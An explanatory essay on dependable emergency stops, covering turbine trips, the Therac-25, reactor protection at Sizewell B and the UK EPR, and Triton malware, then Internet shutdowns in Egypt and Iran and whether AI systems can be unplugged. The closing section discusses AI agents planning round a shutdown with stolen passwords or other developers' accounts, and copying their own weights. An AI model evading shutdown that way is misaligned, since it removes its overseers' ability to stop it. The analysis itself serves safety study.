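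A dead-man handle stops a train if the driver lets go of it. Releasing the handle cuts the power and lets air out of a pipe that runs the length of the train, and the fall in pressure applies the brakes on every carriage. The brakes also apply if a hose bursts or the train breaks in two, because the pipe loses air in the same way. But the handle detects only that something is holding it down, so it won't stop the train if the driver wedges it in place or collapses on top of it. Railways often add a device that requires the driver to respond at intervals.

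In many nuclear reactors, electromagnets hold control rods above the core. When the current stops, the magnets release the rods, which fall into the core and absorb the neutrons that sustain the chain reaction, ending it within seconds. Radioactive decay still produces heat, at first about 6 or 7 per cent of the reactor's full output. The operators have to keep cooling the core, so cutting power to the cooling pumps may be unsafe, unlike cutting power to the magnets.

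### Rules that make a stop dependable

Oil pressure holds the turbine's stop valves open, air pressure holds the train's brakes off, and an electric current holds the reactor's rods out of the core. These devices are fail-safe because losing the pressure or current stops the machine, so operators notice a leak or a broken wire immediately.

Some protections need electrical power to stop the machine. General Electric's 1974 instructions describe a backup overspeed trip that acts by energising a circuit at about 112 per cent of rated speed. If a wire in that circuit broke, the turbine would run normally and nobody would notice until a test or an emergency. General Electric told operators to test the circuit once a week.

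A stop also has to latch, so that the machine stays stopped after the signal that triggered it ends. *Operating Experience Feedback Report* (Ornstein, 1995), a study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes an accident in which a stop failed to latch, at the Salem Unit 2 nuclear plant in New Jersey on 9 November 1991. During a monthly test of the turbine's protections, an operator was holding a lever that disabled the mechanical overspeed trip. Oil pressure dropped for about a second and a half, which shut down the reactor and began to close the turbine's steam valves. An electromagnetic valve, called a solenoid valve, should have drained the hydraulic oil to keep the steam valves closed, but it was stuck. The steam valves reopened when the oil pressure recovered.

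By then the generator had disconnected from the grid, so the incoming steam accelerated the turbine. Two more solenoid valves, which should have limited the turbine to about 103 per cent of its rated speed, were also stuck. The turbine reached an estimated 2,900 revolutions a minute instead of 1,800. Blades broke through a steel casing more than 3 centimetres thick, and leaking hydrogen exploded. The reactor remained safely shut down and the only injury was a case of smoke inhalation, but the plant was out of service for six months. Westinghouse, the turbine's manufacturer, later recommended several changes, including a circuit to latch the emergency signal.

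A person should have to reset the latch as a separate action. The cause of a stop may still be present when the pressure or speed returns to normal, and a machine that restarts by itself could injure someone inspecting it. Factory emergency stops follow this rule, although ISO did not explicitly require manual reset and mechanical latching until 2006.

Finally, somebody has to test the device on a schedule, because a trip may sit unused for years and then have to work within a fraction of a second. Taylor and Smith regard sticking as a bigger problem than the mechanical trip's small built-in delay. They note that operators often say "let's wait for a little bit" when a trip is slow in a test, which they cannot do in a real emergency. General Electric's instructions call for exercising the trip weekly, or at every start if the turbine starts at least that often, and for checking the actual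 trip speed every 6 to 12 months. If the turbine passes its permitted trip speed without the device acting, the operators must shut the turbine down immediately and repair it.

The Salem accident shows that safety tests can fail to protect a machine even when staff carry them out. Some routine tests checked several solenoid valves together, so they could not reveal that one had failed. Three weeks before the accident, a test did indicate that both valves meant to limit overspeed were faulty. Staff did not believe both could have failed at once, so they blamed the test procedure and allowed the turbine to start.

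The manufacturer had estimated the chance that a turbine would throw out fragments at between one in a million and one in ten million per year of operation. Ornstein put the rate of destructive overspeed events at about one in a thousand, based on the single accident at Salem. One event is weak evidence for a rate, but he explains the gap convincingly. The manufacturer's estimate assumed maintenance and testing that the plant had not done, and it left out common-cause failures.

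Tests also need to reproduce the conditions of a real emergency. Taylor and Smith describe a pump turbine whose owner had tested its trip at reduced speed for years. When a safety audit required a test at full speed, the turbine reached 8,000 revolutions a minute without tripping, and the operators had to use a separate emergency trip. Above about 6,200 revolutions a minute, the speed sensor missed some pulses.

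Testing a mechanical overspeed trip at its true setting means running the turbine too fast. EPRI cites insurers' estimates that half of the catastrophic overspeed accidents at power plants happened during such tests. It also reports that a mechanical trip may act up to 50 revolutions a minute above or below its setting, which is nearly 3 per cent for a turbine that runs at 1,800 revolutions a minute. EPRI therefore recommended digital trips, which operators can test at normal speed. Engineers elsewhere still have reasons to keep protections that contain no computer.

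### Emergency stops and braking under power

Removing power is the usual way to make a stop dependable, but for some machines it matters when the power is removed. *Implementing Emergency Stop Systems*, a guide from the supplier Motor Control Warehouse, explains that the three stop categories mentioned earlier also appear in IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines.

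| Stop category | What happens to the power | Example of a suitable machine | Emergency stop under ISO 13850? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The control removes it immediately | A small conveyor that halts almost at once | Yes |
| 1 | The motor uses it to brake, then the control removes it | A heavy spindle that would otherwise coast | Yes |
| 2 | It stays on after the machine has stopped | A robot waiting for its next part | No |

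A category 0 stop is the simplest because it does not depend on the motor or its controller. The electrical manufacturer Eaton notes that the motor then stops in an uncontrolled way. This is harmless if friction or a spring-loaded brake stops the machine quickly, but a heavy rotating part can remain dangerous long after someone presses the button.

Suppose a spindle has a moment of inertia of 2 kilogram-metres squared, turns at 3,000 revolutions a minute, and loses speed only through a friction torque of 2 newton-metres. If the operator cuts the power, the spindle turns for more than five minutes. If the motor first applies a braking torque of 60 newton-metres, the spindle stops in about ten seconds. This second method, a category 1 stop, is much better for anyone caught in the machine, even though the power stays on for longer.

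Paper mills have a further reason to brake under power. A sheet of paper runs over many rollers of different weights. If each coasted at its own rate, the sheet would tear or wrap around a roller, so the motors have to slow the rollers together.

A category 1 stop relies for a few seconds on the motor's controller to brake the machine quickly, but the controller may be the part that has failed. Designers therefore often add an independent timer that cuts the power after a fixed delay, whether or not the machine has slowed down. If the controller has failed, the machine loses power a few seconds later than it would in a category 0 stop.

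Sometimes one part of a machine must keep its power after everything else has stopped. The sensor manufacturer Leuze says an emergency stop must cover the entire machine unless that would cause hazards. A scrapyard crane that lifts steel with an electromagnet is an exception, because cutting the magnet's current would drop the load on anyone underneath. Its emergency stop must halt the crane's movements but leave the magnet on, preferably with a battery in case the main supply fails.

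## Why do safety engineers still use protections that contain no computer?

Digital protections can test themselves while a machine runs and can combine many measurements. But a program can contain an undiscovered error, and every copy will contain it too. It is also very hard to prove that such errors are rare enough for the most dangerous machines. Engineers therefore often keep a simpler protection, with no computer, alongside the digital one. The best-known example of the harm that can result from leaving it out is a radiotherapy machine from the 1980s.

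### The Therac-25 accidents

The Therac-25, made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), treated cancer patients with either electrons or X-rays. For electron treatment, magnets spread a weak beam of electrons over the treatment area. For X-ray treatment, the machine fired a beam about 100 times as strong at a metal target, which turned some of the beam's energy into X-rays. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path. The danger was that the strong beam might fire with no target in the way.

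AECL's earlier Therac-20 had hardware interlocks against this and independent circuits that monitored the beam. AECL left some of these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six known accidents between June 1985 and January 1987 in which the machine gave patients massive overdoses, some of them fatal.

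One of these accidents happened at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, on 21 March 1986. The operator typed X for X-rays, although the patient was due to receive electrons. She noticed the mistake, moved the cursor back and changed the X to an E within a few seconds. By then the machine had begun setting its magnets for X-rays, which took about eight seconds, and the program failed to register a change made during that time. One part of the program moved the turntable to the electron position, while another kept the beam at X-ray strength.

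The screen showed that the machine was ready, so the operator turned on the beam. The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", along with a dose reading that suggested the patient had received too little radiation. Minor faults were common, and she pressed the key to proceed, as operators usually did. The beam fired again. The prescribed dose was 180 rads, a unit of absorbed radiation. Later simulations estimated that the patient, who died five months after the treatment, had received between 16,500 and 25,000 rads in a small area of his back.

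According to *The Therac-25 Incidents*, the Therac-20 had the same software error as the Therac-25, but its hardware interlocks limited the consequences. At a hospital in Chicago, students who typed in odd combinations of settings blew the machine's fuses, and nobody was hurt. The fuses also hid the error for years, because staff treated blown fuses as a nuisance.

AECL first responded to the Tyler accidents by telling hospitals to disable the key that moved the cursor up. In January 1987 a patient in Yakima, Washington, received an overdose because of a different error, which correcting the first had not fixed. A counter in the program returned to zero on every 256th pass, and whenever it was zero the program skipped a check on the turntable's position.

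AECL then added a circuit that worked independently of the software. The Therac-25 delivered its beam in short pulses, and Leveson and Turner explain that the new circuit shut the beam off after a single pulse of high energy and current. It did this regardless of which programming error or broken part had produced the pulse.

Leveson notes in *Medical Devices*, a later account, that nobody officially investigated the accidents, so the record of how AECL developed and checked the software is incomplete. But AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors. It put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong type of treatment at 4 in a billion, without justifying the number. AECL trusted its software so much that it had little reason to pay for the missing hardware interlocks.

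### How much does a second protection add?

Suppose that a machine has two protections and that each fails once in every 10,000 demands, a demand being an occasion when the machine needs protecting. If the failures are independent, both protections fail together once in 100 million demands:

1/10,000 × 1/10,000 = 1/100,000,000

This multiplication ignores common-cause failures, such as a flood that disables both protections. Engineers often allow for them with a simple model in which a fraction β (beta) of each protection's failures have a cause that also disables the other. If each fails with probability p, the chance that both fail is approximately:

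βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The first term covers failures with a shared cause, and the second covers coincidental failures. With p at 1 in 10,000 and β at 1 per cent, the first term is 1 in a million and the second is about 1 in 100 million. The pair therefore fails about once in a million demands, which is 100 times the rate given by the multiplication. If β is 10 per cent, the pair fails about once in 100,000 demands, so it is only a tenth as likely to fail as the first protection alone.

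A third protection of the same kind adds very little, because a shared cause that disables the first two will probably disable it too. Making each protection more reliable reduces the risk of them all failing together, but only in proportion. To do much better, engineers have to reduce β by choosing protections that differ in how they work, who designed them and what powers them. For identical copies of a program, β can be close to 100 per cent for programming errors, since the same input produces the same wrong answer in every copy.

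A backup with no program in it can therefore be valuable even if it is less reliable than the computer it backs up. British nuclear regulators have applied this reasoning to two reactor designs.

### Sizewell B

Sizewell B, the only pressurised water reactor operating in the United Kingdom, has two systems that can shut it down. A minister told Parliament during planning that a computerised primary system would protect against all faults, and a non-computerised secondary system would protect against "the less unlikely faults" (Hansard, 1989).

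The secondary system uses laddics, which are ladder-shaped magnetic components that perform simple logic without a program. It covers fewer faults than the primary system, and the designers concentrated on the more frequent ones, where a second protection reduces risk the most. If a fault occurs once in a million years, a computer that fails once in 10,000 demands already makes an unprotected accident extremely unlikely. If the fault occurs every year, the same computer would fail to protect against it about once in 10,000 years.

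The government still required the operator to show that the primary system was safe, even though there was a secondary one. In a 1991 written answer (Hansard, *Sizewell B*), a minister said the nuclear inspectorate would not allow the primary system's software to be used until the operator had made an acceptable safety case, meaning a documented argument with evidence that the system is safe enough.

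The operator claimed that the computer-based primary system would fail no more than once in 10,000 demands and that, for the most frequent faults, it and the magnetic system would fail together no more than once in 10 million. Together, these figures mean that the magnetic system may fail no more than once in every 1,000 times the computer fails.

Daly and Orme (1992), in *The reliability of the Sizewell 'B' reactor protection system*, report that the rates the assessors assigned to common-cause failures limited these claims, rather than the rate of random failures in individual parts. Common-cause rates are harder to measure because such failures are rare and the next one may have a cause nobody has thought of. The figure of 1 in 10 million is therefore partly an engineering judgement.

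### The system added to the UK EPR

The companies EDF and AREVA later proposed a newer reactor, the EPR, for Britain. Their original design protected the reactor with two computer platforms. Teleperm XS ran the main Protection System, while SPPA-T2000 controlled the plant in normal operation and provided a second way to shut the reactor down.

The Health and Safety Executive's *Step 3 Control and Instrumentation Assessment* sets out serious objections that the regulator raised in 2009. The companies claimed failure rates of 1 in 100,000 for the processing parts of the Protection System and 1 in 10,000 for the second platform, which gave a combined rate of 1 in a billion. That was 100 times lower than the rate claimed for Sizewell B, although Sizewell B had a backup with no computer and the EPR did not. Under international guidance, 1 in 10,000 was normally the lowest failure rate that anyone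 could credibly claim for a single computerised system.

The regulator also doubted that the two platforms were independent. The same company had originally developed both and, as far as the regulator knew, had not developed the second to the standards for nuclear protection systems. The platforms also exchanged a great deal of data. Less important systems could send signals into the Protection System, whereas British practice allowed information to flow only outwards from it. That restriction is meant to prevent a fault in an ordinary control system from interfering with the system that shuts the reactor down.

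EDF and AREVA studied whether they could claim lower reliability for the computers. They found almost no room to do so, because more cautious figures would have brought the estimated risk close to, or above, a basic limit in the regulator's safety principles. If a plant's safety estimate depends on a number that nobody can prove, the designers have to change the plant. The Health and Safety Executive suggested a hardware backup like the one at Olkiluoto 3, an EPR in Finland.

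The companies agreed to add one, which they called the Non-Computerised Safety System, and to make most network communication with the Protection System one-way. They also reduced their claims for the computers:

| Protection | Technology | Original claim | Revised claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection System | Teleperm XS computers | Fails 1 time in 100,000 | Fails 1 time in 10,000 |
| Systems on the second platform | SPPA-T2000 computers | Fail 1 time in 10,000 | Fail 1 time in 100 |
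| Non-Computerised Safety System | Hardwired circuits | Not in the design | Fails 1 time in 1,000 |

Multiplying the three revised figures gives 1 in a billion, the same as before. But the revised design copes better with a shared fault, because the new system, though claimed to be less reliable than the main computer, should fail for different reasons. Suppose a single fault disables both computer platforms once in 100,000 demands. In the original design, that fault would leave the reactor with no automatic protection. With a separate system that fails once in 1,000 demands, the reactor would lose all automatic protection only once in 100 million demands.

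EDF and AREVA's *PCSR* (2012), their safety report for the design, describes the hardwired system, which shuts down the reactor and starts some of the emergency equipment if the plant loses all its computerised controls. Four sets of circuits, each in a separate division of the plant, compare measurements with fixed limits and act when two of the four agree. Operators can also send commands by wire from conventional switches in the control room directly to the equipment. The system can send information to the plant's computers for display, but only through a one-way link. Even the modules that distribute its power must come from a different organisation than those for the computers.

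Complete separation proved difficult. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Step 4 Control and Instrumentation Assessment* (2011) points out that the new system shared some sensors with the computers, as well as the equipment that prepares the sensors' signals. Parts of that equipment contained computers. A single fault there could have misled all three protections, however different they were otherwise. Leveson's *The Therac-25*, a look back after 30 years, found the same weakness more widely, with software often controlling the hardware backups that designers still use.

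EDF and AREVA later proposed different signal equipment for the separate protections. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *GDA Step 4 and Close-out for Control and Instrumentation Assessment* (2013) accepted their proposals as sufficient at that stage, although the companies had not yet finished the detailed design. The reliability figures were therefore promises about equipment that did not exist yet, so the EPR case is better evidence of what regulators demand than of how well such systems perform. The Office for Nuclear Regulation accepted this arrangement again when it reviewed another design, the UK HPR1000, and concluded that a hardware-based secondary system made the layers of protection different enough from one another.

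### What testing can prove about software

An obvious alternative is to test the software until everyone is satisfied, but the number of tests needed grows quickly. Suppose that a system fails with probability p on each demand. The chance that it passes n independent tests without a failure is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

To claim with 99 per cent confidence that p is below 1 in 10,000, testers need enough tests that a system with a worse failure rate would have had at most a 1 per cent chance of passing them all:

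(1 − 0.0001)ⁿ ≤ 0.01

n ≥ ln(0.01) / ln(0.9999) ≈ 46,000

The testers therefore need about 46,000 tests in a row without a failure. If each takes ten minutes to run and reset, the series lasts about 320 days. A claim of 1 in 100,000 needs ten times as many tests, and a claim of 1 in a billion needs 4.6 billion. If the system fails once during the series, the testers need about 66,000 tests in total to support the original claim. If the developers correct the error, they have a new program, so strictly speaking the count starts again.

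For the EPR, the Office for Nuclear Regulation expected 50,000 tests of the Protection System on representative hardware. EDF and AREVA committed to at least 5,000 and agreed to study whether more were practicable. Passing 5,000 tests without a failure would support a claim of only about 1 failure in 1,100 demands at 99 per cent confidence. Confidence in the claim of 1 in 10,000 would be 39 per cent.

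The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real demands in type and frequency. AECL could have run 46,000 Therac-25 treatments with a slow typist and never triggered the error that injured the patient in Tyler. Testers can only sample situations they expect, and the most dangerous errors may occur only under a combination of conditions that nobody expected.

Simple hardware is easier to check because it has fewer possible states. A circuit that acts when two of four signals agree has only 16 combinations of inputs, and a technician can try them all in minutes. A program that depends on 32 yes-or-no inputs has more than 4 billion. The behaviour of physical devices also tends to change gradually as conditions change. A spring that releases correctly at 109 and 111 per cent of normal speed will almost certainly release at 110, but a program can work correctly at both of those speeds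 and still fail at 110.

Engineers have other evidence for software besides testing. The regulator also expected EDF and AREVA to analyse the program's code without running it, and to check that the compiler had correctly turned it into machine instructions. Judging by aviation, such methods can work very well. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) state in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* that no accident of a modern aircraft has resulted from a failure to verify that its systems met their safety requirements. Manufacturers achieved this mainly with slow and expensive code reviews, analysis and tests.

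This is the best evidence that some safety software can be trusted. But much of it comes from aircraft already in service, and a regulator has to decide about a new reactor before the reactor has any operating record. The aviation methods also depend on engineers understanding how the program works, and engineers mostly don't understand how a large AI model works.

Bloomfield and Rushby attribute the accidents that did happen to wrong or incomplete requirements. Their example is the Boeing 737 MAX, whose designers did not deal properly with the failure of a single sensor that measures the angle of the airflow. Leveson and Turner likewise found that most computer-related accidents involve errors in the software's requirements, and that the Therac-25 was unusual in this respect. Removing the computer does not correct such errors, because a spring set to the wrong pressure limit will enforce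 that limit just as a program would.

### Triton and deliberate attack

The failures described so far were accidental, but safety computers can also be attacked. In 2017, attackers put malware, later named Triton, into the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. These controllers, sold by Schneider Electric under the name Triconex, are computers that monitor a process separately from its ordinary controls and shut it down if, for example, the pressure or temperature passes a limit. The attackers had reached the equipment meant to protect the plant if the ordinary controls failed.

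The plant shut down twice that year, in June and in August. Staff restarted it after the first shutdown without discovering the intrusion. After the second, investigators found the malware, and the security company FireEye described it publicly in December. In 2022, the US Department of Justice unsealed an indictment accusing an employee of a Russian government research institute of taking part. According to the indictment, the malware could have let the attackers damage the plant and injure people nearby. Instead, it caused a fault in the controllers, which then shut the plant down.

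The outcome was partly due to the good design of the programmable controllers, which stopped the process when they detected an internal problem, as their makers intended. But the plant's safety also depended on the attackers making a mistake. If the malware had worked, the controllers might have appeared normal until the plant needed them.

Each Triconex controller contains three processors that run the same program and vote on the result. This protects very well against one processor wearing out, but it offers little protection against someone who changes the program in all three. Calculations that assume independent failures don't apply to an attacker, who can look for a shared weakness and use it at the worst moment. Even an accurate failure rate of 1 in 10,000 is almost no help in predicting what will happen when somebody is trying to cause the failure.

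A spring-loaded relief valve has no program to change and no network connection, so an attacker would normally have to reach it in person. But an attacker who controls the rest of the plant might create a hazard that the valve cannot sense, or produce gas faster than the valve can release it. Engineers therefore have to size and place such devices assuming that the computers may be making matters worse.

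### What these protections cannot do

Protections without a computer work best when they respond to a single quantity that is easy to measure, but some dangers are more complicated. In a reactor like the EPR, the water touching the fuel can boil so violently that a layer of steam forms and insulates the fuel, which then overheats. How close the reactor is to that point depends on pressure, temperature, flow and the distribution of power in the core. The EPR's computerised Protection System calculates this margin continuously, which is much harder with relays and springs. Similarly, the circuit AECL added to the Therac-25 could detect an excessive pulse, but not that the operator had selected the wrong patient's prescription.

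Their settings also drift as parts age. In the turbine trip described earlier, a 60-newton spring releases a weight at about 110 per cent of the rated speed. If the spring loses 5 per cent of its force, the weight flies out at about 107 per cent. This is safe, but it makes spurious trips more likely because the trip speed is closer to the normal operating speed. Sticking is more dangerous because it delays the trip.

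Designers use voting to limit false shutdowns. Suppose that each of four hardwired channels wrongly signals danger 1 per cent of the time, independently of the others. If any one channel can stop the machine, there is a false signal to stop almost 4 per cent of the time. Requiring at least two channels to agree reduces that to about 0.06 per cent. If each channel also independently misses 1 per cent of real dangers, the system misses a danger only when at least three channels miss it, which happens about 4 times in a million.

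The EPR's hardwired system involves a related compromise. According to EDF and AREVA, its internal signals are fail-safe, so losing one counts as a vote to shut down, and duplicate circuits keep these votes from causing too many spurious trips. The final command to the shutdown equipment, however, needs electrical power. A backup that stopped the reactor whenever it lost its own power would be safer in one respect, but it would also shut down a plant whose main protection was still working.

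Changing a hardwired protection takes physical work, so a remote attacker cannot do it. This also makes mistakes slow to correct. If engineers discover that a limit is wrong, somebody has to visit every machine and adjust or replace a part, while a software update could reach all of them in a day. Hardwired protections therefore suit limits that rarely change, such as the pressure at which a vessel bursts, but not machines whose operators are still discovering the dangers.

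Nuclear engineers deal with the lack of detail partly by restricting how they run the plant. They define what Bloomfield and Rushby call a protection envelope, a set of limits on pressure, temperature, flow and neutron flux (the intensity of the neutrons in the core). As long as the reactor stays inside those limits, the protection does not need detailed information about the core. The limits must be cautious because simple measurements are not enough to distinguish every safe condition from every dangerous one, so the operator gives up some output.

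## Why does the Internet have no off switch, and is an AI system like it?

A turbine trip shuts down one machine, which one company runs in a known place. The Internet belongs to no single company and reaches nearly everywhere. Anthony Aguirre has warned that AI systems could become just as hard to turn off. Several governments have still shut down the Internet within their own borders, and their methods help show what makes a network hard to stop and whether an AI system has the same features.

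### A network with no centre

The Internet moves data by packet switching. A computer that sends a photograph divides it into small packets and labels each with the numerical address of its destination. Machines called routers read the label and pass the packet from one to the next until it arrives. Packets from one photograph can take different paths, and the receiving computer puts them back in order. An old telephone exchange reserved one circuit for each call, so a break in the circuit ended the call. When a link breaks on the Internet, routers can send the remaining packets another way.

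The routers belong to tens of thousands of networks, which telephone companies, universities, governments and other organisations run independently. No central computer plans the routes between them. Neighbouring networks exchange lists of the addresses they can reach, using a set of rules called the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP).

In January 2011, for example, the Egyptian government's website had an address in a block of 256. The block operator's routers announced it to neighbouring networks, which added themselves to the path and passed the announcement on, until networks all over the world had a route to the website. To take the block offline, the operator only had to withdraw the announcement. A neighbour that receives a withdrawal deletes the route, looks for another, and passes the withdrawal on if it finds none. CircleID's *Egyptian Government Shuts Down Most Internet and Cell Services*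 (2011) explains that this takes some time, and that the routers keep sending each other updates about the changing paths until it is done.

An operator can therefore withdraw its own addresses within minutes but has no power over anyone else's. Some services are more centralised, such as the domain name system, which converts website names into numerical addresses. If it failed, most people would find the Internet unusable, but computers that already had each other's addresses could still exchange packets.

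Shutting down the whole Internet would require nearly all its operators to cooperate, and this gets harder quickly as their number grows. Suppose each operator independently has a 99 per cent chance of obeying an order to disconnect. With six operators, the chance that all of them obey is about 94 per cent. With 1,000, it is about 1 in 23,000. Real operators do not decide independently, because a government can threaten many of them at once, but only those within its reach.

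### Egypt in January 2011

Egypt's government had few operators to deal with. *Analysis of Country-wide Internet Outages Caused by Censorship* (Dainotti, Squarcella and colleagues, 2011) describes a state-dominated network in which a few large companies used the submarine cables that run through the Suez canal. Most or all of the cables' circuits led to one site, the Ramses Exchange, which was also the main connection point for the state-controlled telecommunications company.

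On 27 January 2011, two days after major protests began against President Hosni Mubarak, Egypt's government ordered a complete shutdown of the Internet. At 20:00 GMT, routers abroad had routes to 2,928 blocks of Egyptian addresses. About 2,500 of these disappeared in the 20 minutes after 22:12, and by 23:30 only 176 were left, a fall of 94 per cent. The mobile operator Vodafone confirmed that it had been instructed to shut down services in parts of the country, according to CircleID's *Internet in Egypt Offline* (2011).

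One provider, Noor, seemed unaffected at first. Dainotti and colleagues do not name the operators they studied, but they describe one, almost certainly Noor, that kept all 83 of its address blocks online until the evening of 31 January. Observers speculated that the government had spared Noor because its customers included the stock exchange and two large banks.

The operators began announcing their routes again at about 09:30 GMT on 2 February, roughly five and a half days after the main withdrawal. More than 2,500 blocks were back within half an hour. The protests intensified despite the shutdown, and Mubarak resigned on 11 February.

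The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) estimated that Egypt's internet shutdown cost about $90 million, or $18 million a day, according to AP's *Egypt internet clampdown cost $90 mln, OECD says* (2011). This is a minimum because, according to CIPESA's *OECD estimates economic impact of shutting down internet and mobile phone services* (2011), it covers only lost revenue from the blocked services and leaves out losses in e-commerce, tourism and call centres. The OECD also expected longer-term harm, because Egypt would find it harder to assure foreign companies that its networks were reliable.

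### Iran in 2026

Fifteen years later, Iran's authorities used a more selective method. Most of the country's international traffic passes through the state telecommunications company, TIC, and a much smaller gateway serves mainly universities. On 8 January 2026, during nationwide protests, TIC began withdrawing its routes for IPv6, the newer of the Internet's two addressing systems. *From Stealth Blackout to Whitelisting* (Madory, 2026) notes that IPv6 normally carries less than 1 per cent of the traffic into Iran, so few people would have noticed. Traffic on the older system, IPv4, began to fall sharply nearly five hours later and took more than two hours to stop.

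About 98 per cent of the IPv4 routes stayed in place. Packets could still reach the edge of the Iranian network, but equipment there blocked them. Withdrawing the routes would have cut off everyone, as in Egypt, whereas filtering lets the authorities admit approved users and block the rest. The January shutdown was still blunt, because it also disrupted domestic networks and phone services, as Filterwatch (2026) found.

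A second shutdown began on 28 February, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Traffic fell to well under 1 per cent of its previous level, according to Cloudflare's *Iran Internet partially restored May 2026* (2026). IODA, a monitoring project at Georgia Tech, independently found that the response to its test signals dropped to about 3 per cent (*From War to Sovereignty*, 2026). Kentik, a network-monitoring company, called this shutdown the longest in the country's history.

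Service began to return on 26 May, after 87 days. Traffic that day peaked at 40 per cent of the year's highest level, and nearly all the new web requests came from Tehran. Two weeks later, use was back to about its level just before the war, but that was only half the level at the start of the year, according to SRF's *Iran hebt Internetsperre auf*.

*Iranians back online after a government-imposed blackout* (Rezvani, 2026) reports that Iran's chamber of commerce put the cost of the blackout at $30 million a day, while IODA cites an estimate of about $40 million. Over 87 days, that comes to between $2.6 billion and $3.5 billion. Experts told Rezvani that the cost was ultimately why the government restored access. SRF cites reports by Iranian media in exile that President Masoud Pezeshkian had to threaten to resign before the decision went through.

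Some Iranians stayed online through Starlink, whose satellites link a user's dish to networks abroad. The Iranian government does not control the company, so it has jammed the signal in some cities and passed a law that equates using Starlink with espionage, which is punishable by death. Madory concedes that no such workaround could restore service to 90 million people.

### The American debate of 2010

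According to *Internet Kill Switch Legislation* (Berkeley Technology Law Journal, 2011), the American network is harder to shut down than Egypt's because it is more complex and less centralised. But Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 lets a president who proclaims a state or threat of war close "any facility or station for wire communication". *Preventing Unwarranted Communications Shutdowns Act*, from Rep. Eshoo's office, cites a 2010 Senate committee report that took this to mean the president could "shut a network down". According to David Opderbeck's article *Does the Communications Act of 1934 contain a hidden Internet kill switch?*, President Wilson had used similar powers under an earlier law to put all radio stations under the authority of the US Navy during the First World War.

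A 2009 Senate bill would have let the president order "the limitation or shutdown of Internet traffic" to and from compromised critical systems. Its sponsors removed that power after criticism. In June 2010, Senators Joe Lieberman, Susan Collins and Tom Carper introduced another bill that would have let the president impose emergency measures on the most critical infrastructure during a cyberattack. In *Statements on Introduced Bills and Joint Resolutions*, Lieberman (2010) said the measures would expire after 30 days unless the president extended them, and would have to be the least disruptive ones that could deal with the threat.

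Critics called this a "kill switch" too. The sponsors replied in the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Myth vs. Reality* (2010) that a president with a precise power would be far less likely to use the sweeping one from 1934. This argument was reasonable, but it implies that the old power would have remained available. Civil liberties groups complained more specifically that the bill did not adequately define "critical infrastructure". Senator Rand Paul made a similar objection to the AI Emergency Button Act in September 2026.

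The bill expired without passing. Days after Egypt's shutdown began, the bill's sponsors called the Egyptian government's actions "totally wrong", as TV Technology's *Cybersecurity senators say they wouldn't give U.S. president authority to kill Internet* reports. Their next version explicitly denied the president and every other federal official the authority to shut down the Internet. Collins added that experts questioned whether a shutdown was even technically possible in the United States, according to Horbrook (2011), *Senators Seek Ban on Internet 'Kill Switch'*. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Peters and Colleagues Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Unplug Internet ‘Kill Switch’* describes a 2020 bill from another group of senators that would have removed the shutdown power from Section 706 itself, but Congress did not pass it.

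None of these laws or bills created a mechanism for stopping the Internet. A president could order American operators to disconnect, but each would have to use its own equipment to do it, and foreign operators could ignore the order. An order to stop a hosted AI model is simpler to carry out because it can go to a single developer.

### An infrastructure and an agent compared

The answers for AI depend on where the model runs, so the table separates agents that use a hosted model from agents that use an open-weight one.

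| Question | The Internet | Agents using a hosted model | Agents using an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns it? | Tens of thousands of network operators | One developer controls the model; customers own many of the harnesses | Anyone can hold a copy |
| Does it have a boundary? | No fixed one, since any network can join | The model runs on a known set of machines, but its agents act far beyond them | No one has a full list of the copies |
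| Does it pursue goals? | No, it carries its users' traffic | Yes, in carrying out tasks | Yes, in carrying out tasks |
| Can it copy itself? | No, people extend it | Some agents can start others; copying the weights would take access that the developer guards | An agent with enough access and hardware could copy the whole system |
| Who depends on it? | Most businesses, governments and households | The developer's customers and the people they serve | The people running each copy and those they serve |
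| Can it react to being stopped? | Routers switch to other paths by fixed rules | An agent might plan a way round the stop | An agent might do the same, with no developer able to cut off its model |

The Internet carries hospital records and malware by the same rules, and it has no goal that a shutdown would block. It does react to damage, and during Egypt's shutdown some of the state operator's addresses stayed reachable because routers switched to a different foreign carrier. But a router chooses only among the routes its neighbours have announced, while an AI agent could look for ways around a shutdown that nobody had offered it, such as a stolen password or an account with another developer.

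Unlike the Internet, a hosted model has an owner who can stop it without anyone else's agreement. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from all its customers in June, and no company could do the same to the Internet. Stopping the Internet is mainly a problem of getting many people to act together, while the main worry with a hosted model is that the system might work against the few people who need to act.

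### What makes a system hard to unplug

Sourbut's essay *Can't we just unplug it?* describes six properties that make a system hard to shut down: rapidity, imperceptibility, robustness, dependence, defence and expansionism. Any one of them can be enough if it is strong. The essay, which grew out of a discussion at the UK's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, sets aside whether a system has a motive to avoid shutdown, so the list applies to infrastructure as well as to agents.

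Robustness here means having no single point of failure. Sourbut observes that software engineers treat such a point as a serious flaw, and even plan for somebody pulling out a plug. The Internet and a large hosted model are both robust in this sense, since each can lose a building and keep working. But one developer controls all of the model's spare data centres. Duplicate equipment protects a service against accidents, and having independent owners also protects it against an order to stop. Egypt's network had plenty of equipment, but it went down in 20 minutes because so few organisations controlled it. Sourbut finds it unclear how anyone could mitigate robustness, which seems too pessimistic for hosted models. A developer can keep its spare machines and still make sure one command or one small group of people can stop them all.

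Speed is a much greater problem with AI. The Internet spread over decades, so people had time to understand it, though they mostly used that time to build more on top of it. An AI system could become dangerous before anyone had time to respond, particularly if AI speeds up AI research. Sourbut thinks quicker shutdown mechanisms would be a minor help at most. That is probably right if a system's abilities jump suddenly, but quicker mechanisms would help a lot in an ordinary case of account misuse, where much of the delay comes from people deciding what to do.

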